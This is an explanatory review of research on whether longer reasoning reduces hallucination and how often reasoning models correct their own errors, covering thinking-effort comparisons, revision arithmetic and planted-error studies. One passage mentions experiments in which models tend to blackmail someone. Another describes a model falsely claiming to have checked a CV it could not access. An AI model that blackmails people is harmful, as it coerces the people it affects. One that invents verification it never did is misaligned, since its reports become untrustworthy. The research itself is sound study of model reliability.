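Testing the same model with thinking on and off removes differences in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this with six models in an appendix. "Test-time scaling" means giving a model more computation when it answers. The table shows the paper's results on SimpleQA, first with thinking off and then at a low setting. The answer rates are calculated from the other two columns.

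| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 42% → 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 61% → 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 81% → 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 53% → 37% |

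The GPT-5 results are the best support for the claim. With thinking on, the model attempted more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers, so its error rate when answering fell from 55% to 26%. It used an average of only 477 thinking tokens. Abstention cannot explain the improvement, but better recall could. The totals don't show whether GPT-5 first wrote a wrong answer and then replaced it.

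Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell the most, by 47 points. Its accuracy also dropped slightly, so the whole improvement came from declining to answer. GPT-5 mini's rate fell by 42 points, 7 from higher accuracy and 35 from declining to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hallucinated more with thinking on because they attempted more questions. When they answered, they were wrong about as often as they were without thinking (70% without and 68% with for Gemini, 62% without and 64% with for Claude).

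Thinking helped more on FRAMES, whose questions each require several facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 8.3% to 17.0%. One question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Thinking lets the model write down the year of Picasso's death before it looks for the album, which is useful even if the model makes no mistakes to correct.

Two other studies also compared the same model with thinking on and off. Yao and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA. Yin and colleagues tested models on questions where the only available tool was irrelevant, and found that thinking raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B.

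### One model thinking for longer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept thinking on and varied its length in 14 reasoning models. They set effort levels for six models, including GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, and thinking budgets of 256 to 4,096 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models. For five smaller open models, they used budget forcing, appending "Wait" up to 12 times. They first released the study in September 2025 and have since revised it, running experiments until March 2026.

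The researchers asked each model 800 questions from SimpleQA, all 824 from FRAMES and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what people want to know, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". The models had no search or other tools. The researchers told them to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, so those two got a prompt that did not mention abstaining. GPT-4o mini graded the answers using SimpleQA's three grades. Human graders checked 300 of the answers and disagreed with it on 2.

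Longer thinking did little to improve accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens as at low effort but answered about as many questions correctly. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort and nothing after that. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained consistently, because their smallest thinking budgets had cut their reasoning short.

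Hallucination often increased when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, the rate for GPT-5 mini rose by more than 15 points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of the five models under budget forcing, only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hallucinated less. Its rate on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 points as its traces grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. Grok-3 mini improved by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES.

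On SimpleQA, GPT-5 hallucinated on 24.5% of the questions without thinking and on 14.9% at low effort. At high effort the rate rose 9 points, to about 24%, though GPT-5 gave roughly twice as many right answers as it did without thinking. An experiment that compared only no thinking and high effort would therefore find almost no effect on hallucination, while one that stopped at low effort would find that it fell by two-fifths.

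However, a low token budget can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. Zhao and colleagues show summaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about the size of a bail bond in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the summary ends as the model is about to look for the amount, and the model answers "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finishes reasoning and gives a wrong figure. This comparison therefore does not show what happens when a model reconsiders an answer it already has.

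### Why the number of wrong answers changed

To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two reasoning lengths. They looked at questions on which the model hallucinated at only one length. At the other length, it either answered correctly or abstained.

For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared with longer thinking became abstentions and 6.9% became right answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the shares were 88.8% and 11.2%. Self-correction has to end in a right answer, so it can explain at most 6.9% of the avoided errors for Grok and 11.2% for the other model. Some of those right answers may have come from better recall or chance instead. The analysis doesn't compare two runs at the same length, which would show how many answers change at random.

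The increases in hallucination came mostly from questions the model declined at low effort but answered when it thought longer, even though its instructions were still to answer only when sure. For gpt-oss-20b, these questions accounted for 95.0% of new errors on SimpleQA and more than 85% on each of the other two benchmarks. Few of the new errors were therefore on questions it had answered correctly at low effort.

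Zhao and colleagues also tested four models on SimpleQA with a prompt that didn't invite them to abstain, which helps to separate willingness to answer from knowledge. Hallucination rates were much higher with this prompt, at over 90% for Qwen3-8B and over 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a model attempts nearly every question, its hallucination rate can fall only when it gets more answers right. None of the models' rates fell consistently with longer thinking.

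The traces suggest one reason models became more likely to answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour from AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. It also referred to checking the researcher's CV, although it had no access to one. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the model invents details that support its first guess.

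They also measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as hallucinated answers appearing earlier, but that is true only relative to the length of the trace. If a low-effort trace has 500 tokens and a high-effort trace is eight times as long, the wrong answer appears at about token 230 in the low-effort trace and later, at about token 690, in the high-effort one.

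In that longer trace, the model writes another 3,300 tokens after the wrong answer first appears and still ends with it, often after repeating it several times. This is strong evidence that having more room to check an answer does not guarantee that the model will correct it. The sample can't be used to estimate how often corrections occur, because it contains only traces that ended in a wrong answer.

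### When the evidence is available

Longer thinking worked much better when the model could look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of obscure questions that each give several clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, identified through an article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of unanswered questions also fell, from 42% to 39%, so the improvement did not come from declining to answer more often. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens at the longest setting as at the shortest, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

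The contrast fits the idea that a model can repair an error when it has something to check it against. Because the retrieved documents provide outside feedback, such a repair would not count as self-correction in the sense used here. Longer thinking also gives the model time to run more searches, so it may find the right document before it commits to any answer.

Access to the evidence doesn't always prevent wrong answers. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning traces grew longer, the models relied less on the picture and more on what their training made likely.

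### Results from 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but several tests from 2026 allow a similar comparison. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. Hallucination rates are high because models without web search have to cite from memory, and even a true claim is counted if its citation is wrong.

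*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a defined artificial world instead of facts recalled from training. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) is a closed-book test and the closest of the three to SimpleQA. It reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Accuracy minus the net score gives the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. The table shows results for single models at different effort settings. The tests count different things, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

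| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, legal questions | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, legal questions | – | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, artificial world | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, artificial world | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | – | 8.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, closed-book questions | – | – | – | 13% | 13% | 12% |

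Like GPT-5, GPT-5.2 improves greatly when thinking is turned on, but much less consistently as effort increases further. The rise at medium effort may be partly due to chance. The researchers graded nearly 1,500 claims at each setting with thinking on, but these came from only 100 conversations, and models often repeated a bad citation from one turn to the next. Thinking did not help DeepSeek-V3.2, whose average hallucination rate across the four subjects was 75.8% with thinking off and 76.8% with it on.

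The legal results are harder to interpret because Opus 4.5 gave longer answers at high effort. It cited 1,073 different sources, up from 734 at low effort. Fan and colleagues graded at most five claims from each response, which limited the effect of longer answers, but the number of claims counted still rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The longer answers may also have contained more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong. Thinking longer might therefore have helped Opus 4.5 even though its result stayed flat, because its more ambitious answers could have cancelled out the benefit.

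In *HalluWorld*, the small overall rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's hallucination rate came mainly from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 showed almost no change on the same questions, so this effect may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best closed-book results, and its accuracy rose from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum. Hallucination fell by about one point, which is no larger than the rounding in the published figures. All three settings are also near the top of the effort range, so the results don't show the effect of the first few hundred tokens of thinking. On an earlier version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high.

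The Artificial Analysis page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both with a hallucination rate of 4%, but these are different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of effort. As in the original test, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. A model can therefore do well by declining most of what it does not know. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third this way, with 8%.

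OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares different models. It repeats the statement that reasoning models learn through training to "recognize their mistakes". Its factual test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. These conversations may favour the newer model because its predecessors had already failed in them. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, where a model has the least room to correct itself.

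## How often a long trace turns a wrong answer into a right one

Self-correction happens within one trace. To measure it, researchers have to compare the first answer in each trace with the last and count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A model that answers a question wrongly at low effort and correctly at high effort has not necessarily corrected itself, because the two answers come from separate traces.

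### What counts as self-correction

In self-correction, a model replaces its own false statement with a true one because it detected the error without outside feedback. We can test this definition on harder cases using the publication date of *Jane Eyre*, which is 1847 but is easily mistaken for 1857.

Suppose a trace reads, "Could it be 1857? No, Brontë died in 1855. It was 1847." The trace includes a false date as a possibility but never states it as the answer, so there is no wrong answer to correct. Rejecting bad ideas early may well prevent hallucinations, but it is part of reaching a first answer. In practice, the line between a possibility and an answer is blurry, because a model may put a question mark after an answer that it then keeps.

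A trace that gives 1847, checks the date and gives 1847 again contains a check but no correction. Phrases such as "wait, let me verify" can appear whether or not the answer changes, so counting them overstates correction. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correcting behaviour in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, compared with 3–15% from comparison models. Those figures measure how often models appear to correct themselves, not how often their answers improve.

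A model might also write 1857 and then finish with "I don't know". It has withdrawn a false statement without replacing it, and it may not have detected the error. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model, had answered wrongly twice. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice.

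A wrong answer can also become right by chance, but about as many right answers become wrong that way, as with the two random draws in the Brontë example. Corrections therefore suggest something better than chance only if they outnumber the right answers that became wrong.

If a user replies, "No, it was 1847," and the model copies the date, it is using outside feedback, not correcting itself. In Tran's experiment, supplying the right answer repaired 75–95% of the 81 errors, depending on the wording.

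Feedback can also be less obvious. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test. They told each model which of its questions had failed, then asked it to reflect and write replacements. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but the models replaced only failed questions, so the rate could not fall. About 85% of the replacements that failed had the same kind of fault as the original. Weatherhead and colleagues concluded that much of the gain came from chance.

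### When revision raises accuracy

The earlier comparison of repaired and spoiled answers also gives a formula for accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the repair rate (the share of wrong ones that revision makes right) and $h$ the spoiling rate (the share of right ones that it makes wrong, written $s$ earlier). Accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)r.$$

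The first term is the right answers that stay right, and the second is the wrong answers that the model corrects. Accuracy rises only if $(1-a)r > ah$.

Suppose a model repairs 10% of its wrong first answers ($r = 0.10$) and spoils 3% of its right ones ($h = 0.03$). If 80% of its first answers are right, revision lowers its accuracy to 79.6%, because it loses 2.4 percentage points and gains only 2. If 30% are right, revision raises its accuracy to 36.1%, because it loses 0.9 points and gains 7.

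The condition is equivalent to $a < r/(r+h)$. With these rates, revision helps on any test where the model's initial accuracy is below 77% and hurts when it is higher.

On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, a self-correction step improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five non-thinking models, which lowered accuracy by 2.1%. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. This difference is expected, since models get more easy questions right at first and so have more correct answers to change.

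### Repeated rounds of revision

A long trace may revisit an answer many times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the arithmetic to repeated rounds by assuming that $r$ and $h$ stay constant. If $a_t$ is accuracy after $t$ rounds, then

$$a_t = a_{t-1}(1-h) + (1-a_{t-1})r = (1-h-r)\,a_{t-1} + r.$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and spoiled answers balance, at a level $a^*$ where $a^*h = (1-a^*)r$. Solving for $a^*$ gives

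$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1-h-r$:

$$a_t - a^* = (1-h-r)(a_{t-1} - a^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_t = a^* - (1-h-r)^t\,(a^* - a_0).$$

When $1-h-r$ lies between 0 and 1, as it did in the experiments, the gap shrinks towards zero, so the ceiling equals the break-even accuracy for a single round. With $r = 0.10$ and $h = 0.03$, a model that starts at 30% reaches about 54% after five rounds and 65% after ten, but never passes 77%. A model that starts at 80% falls towards 77%.

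Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across various models and tests. They also varied the share of Llama3-8B's first answers that were correct, from none to all, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered that level on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, to below the model's initial accuracy, so further rounds reduced its accuracy.

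The theory does not transfer directly to a long trace, and Yang and colleagues leave long chains of thought to future work. In their experiments, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas a trace retains every earlier attempt and the arguments for it. Constant rates also imply that an error that has survived five rounds is as easy to correct as a new one. If surviving errors are harder to correct, later rounds will correct fewer of them than the formula predicts.

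### Asking models to review their answers

Before reasoning models existed, researchers tested self-correction by asking a model to answer, review its answer and answer again. Several early studies reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on information a model would not normally have. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers, which set $h$ to zero.

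Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
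| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without the help, no model improved. Of the three benchmarks, HotpotQA comes closest to testing hallucination, but the sample had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's six-point fall amounts to six answers.

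Other reported gains came from using more samples. On GSM8K, a method in which copies of a model debate one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. Poor initial instructions explained the gain an earlier study reported on a writing task, where self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

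Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the test itself had caused the losses. One of the review prompts included the instruction to "find problems" with the answer, which suggests that there are some. Liu and colleagues also objected that Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and they argued that this randomness could reverse a sound judgement.

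One study tested four models on up to six benchmarks at zero temperature. With the original prompts, average accuracy fell by about 6 points for GPT-3.5, 9 for GPT-4 and 12 for Llama 3.1, and rose slightly for Mistral. With neutral prompts, all four models improved, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

The reply makes a good case that leading prompts can cause large losses. Temperature is a weaker explanation, because Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both got worse. They also tried a fairly neutral prompt on GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy fell by only half a point on both tests after two reviews.

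The small gains from neutral prompts may not come from detecting errors either. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer CommonSenseQA questions without reasoning, then to review its answers, starting with reasoning. The review raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Accuracy was also 75.92% when they asked the model to reason before its first answer.

Newer models are better at correcting themselves, especially when they can check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them at zero temperature and reported changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so both rates can be calculated. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a model can check its solution by substituting the values. On this task, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and changed 0.5% of its right answers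 to wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the same model corrected 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20% because it had started with few right answers. But a model that abandons nearly two-thirds of its right answers is not reliably detecting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from wrong to right on 10.6% of these questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%, close to the balance that chance would produce.

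d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern when they prompted a small Qwen model to reconsider its answers. On mathematics, the second attempt repaired 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, and accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. These totals correspond to 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. The model gained because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong, and the same rates would have lowered its score on an easy test. On cryptic crosswords, the totals were almost equal, at 5,380 and 5,004.

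### First and final answers in the same trace

In all of these experiments, someone asked the model to revise. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reasoning models do when no one asks them to. They tested eight open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts (complete responses), up to 32 per problem.

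Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and marked every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning the quantity the problem asked for or something one trivial step away from it. An automatic checker graded each candidate. Kang and colleagues defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. Four people reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94% of them.

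More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This was true of models trained by reinforcement learning and of models trained on another model's traces.

The 2% figure is a share of reflections, including those on answers that were already right, and a typical trace contains several reflections. It therefore doesn't measure how often a trace corrects a wrong answer. Comparing first and final answers is more informative. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. The last column divides the fall in wrong answers by the share of first answers that were wrong.

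| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of first errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

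Kang and colleagues estimate that reflection adds 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and uses 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. It reduces the number of wrong first answers by a net 7–19%, which is modest but real. The models must have corrected at least this share of their wrong first answers, because some corrections only offset right answers that they changed to wrong ones. An intervention supports the result. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection appeared to add.

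The benefit varied by benchmark. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which removed two-thirds of the errors in its first answers. On the much harder 2024 AIME, it rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. Errors on easy problems may be slips that the model can catch. But some of these repairs may also be artefacts, because the extraction was wrong for about 6% of the candidates checked. If gpt-oss-120b marked an intermediate number as the first answer, the model would appear to have corrected a mistake it never made.

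Much of the remaining reflection seems unnecessary. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the prompt as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached its first answer. The model wrote 31–53% less after that point, and its accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

More elaborate reflection might correct more wrong answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting models to reflect more elaborately fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had previously failed. But the sample included only failures, so there were no right answers that reflection could have made wrong, and the result can't be used to estimate $h$.

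### Why training on reflection still helps

Models trained on long, reflective traces do well, which is puzzling if reflection rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this by training Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Qwen3-8B. They selected traces that gave the correct answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting copies of them at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

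The models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces with one. They also wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but later correction accounted for only 0.3 points of the gain. More accurate first answers accounted for the other 3.75. When Kang and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, later correction accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. They suggest that reflective traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

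They also tested whether models could learn from examples to correct errors, by varying the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from zero to 100%. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and around 4% for Qwen, with no upward trend.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar result. In two pairs of models from before and after this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. These results offer an alternative explanation for reasoning models' success, that training on long traces improves their first answers.

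### What the count leaves out

*First Try Matters* counts corrections only after the first candidate answer, which usually appears more than halfway through the trace. Before that point, a model could fix a wrong sign or abandon a failing method, and the change would be credited to its first answer. The results therefore don't show how much correction happens earlier.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for visible changes of strategy anywhere in the trace. They analysed over a million traces, mostly from small models they had trained themselves, and found such changes in about 6.3%. Traces with a change were usually less accurate. This was partly because models change course on hard problems, but in mathematics the difference remained at 6 to 8 points when the researchers compared traces for the same problem. Even so, a model may change course because an attempt is already going badly,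 so the change need not have caused the failure.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models can answer correctly while a planted error remains in the trace, so the trace may not show every correction.

Results from mathematics may not apply to other tasks. *TuringSpace* (2026) studied interactive visual puzzles in which models formed a wrong belief early, for example by misreading the screen. Their reasoning traces contained at least one doubt about the belief in 89.4% of attempts, but the models abandoned it in only 7.5%, even though they could check it against a screenshot.

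### Factual questions

No one appears to have published a count of first and final answers within reasoning models' traces on closed-book factual questions. Models may well correct a smaller share of their wrong answers on these questions than in mathematics, where they can derive an answer again by another method. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65 across the parts of one benchmark), and a half-remembered name is hard to verify.

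Tran's experiment does concern facts. Asking Qwen2.5-7B again, up to a fifth turn, corrected only two of the 81 errors that remained after the first repetition. In replications on four models, every correction rate stayed below 15% unless the user supplied an answer. But the prompts asked for brief answers, so the models had no long trace in which to reconsider.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest count for reasoning models. It tests Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions, and the last two are the corresponding $r$ and $h$.

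| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong answers repaired ($r$) | Right answers spoiled ($h$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 26% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 26% | 10% |

At every model size, thinking turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse, so random switching cannot explain the whole difference. Larger models corrected a greater share of their errors and lost fewer right answers. Even so, thinking lost Qwen3-8B almost two right answers for every three it gained.

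These rates do not measure self-correction, because the answer given without thinking never appears in the trace. If Qwen3-8B names the wrong person when it answers directly but recalls the right one in the first line of its trace, the question counts as a change from wrong to right, even though the trace contains no error.

Wang and colleagues also read traces in which thinking had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Many contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Wait, no, maybe that's not right", which also make successful corrections look convincing.

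## Whether a model notices false statements in its own reasoning

Researchers can count changed answers to see which errors a model repaired, but this doesn't measure how many false statements the model did not notice. For example, a reasoning trace may contain a wrong date that never becomes a candidate answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the error into the trace themselves.

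### Planting an error in a trace

In a planted-error experiment, researchers take the beginning of a model's reasoning, add a false statement and let the model continue. They check whether the model identifies the statement as false and whether its final answer is right. For the question about *Jane Eyre*, they could add "It came out in 1857" and compare the result with what the model produces when it continues the same reasoning without that sentence.

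Because every trace contains a known error, the researchers can calculate the share of errors the model recovers from, which they could not do by counting natural revisions. They can also test how recovery changes when they move the error or attribute it to someone else. But a correct final answer does not prove that the model noticed the error, since it may have ignored the planted sentence and solved the problem from the question.

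The method's main weakness is that a planted error may not resemble the model's own. A model's own false statement was, by definition, a plausible continuation of the text before it, while a sentence from elsewhere may stand out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using scenarios in which models tend to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had little effect on the final decision, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The experiment concerned decisions, not facts, but it suggests that planted errors can make recovery look easier than it is.

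### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and the error was "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped right after the error when it was in its own response. The model could do the sum, so lack of knowledge does not explain why it did not correct its own error.

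Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}},$$

where $P_{\text{own}}$ is the share of questions the model gets right when the error is in its own response, and $P_{\text{user}}$ is the share it gets right when the error is in the user's message. A value of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference. A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own response, although it corrects some of the user's.

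Across 14 non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows average accuracy on the benchmark's three parts, including a version in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's response.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's response | Error in model's response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
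| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. However, every question in the benchmark came with an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Budget forcing adds the same word to closed-book reasoning, where it seldom reduced hallucination.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example responses, the median response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its accuracy on the GSM8K problems where its own response contained an error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

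Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, meaning that they corrected their own errors about as often as the user's. But a model with a small blind spot can still miss many errors. On the harder mathematics, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 49.1% of questions right when the error was the user's and 48.9% when it was its own, so it failed on about half the questions despite a blind spot of only 0.5%.

### Why studies of recovery disagree

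*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Tsui. Seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model then altered them, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, while that of QwQ, another reasoning model, fell from 95.2% to 66.4%. Among the non-reasoning models, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1% and the much smaller Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%.

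Silver and colleagues emphasise that even non-reasoning models sometimes correct themselves, and Tsui stresses how often they do not, but their figures are compatible. The larger difference is between models trained to reason at length and other models, though QwQ's ability to correct itself was fragile. Its accuracy was only 24.0% when it had to continue an altered solution begun by another model.

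von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models recovered from most disturbances. They interrupted the traces of nine open models at five points and made seven kinds of change, from inserting random characters to adding a false mathematical statement. Each model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the answers were right. Most models recovered almost every time.

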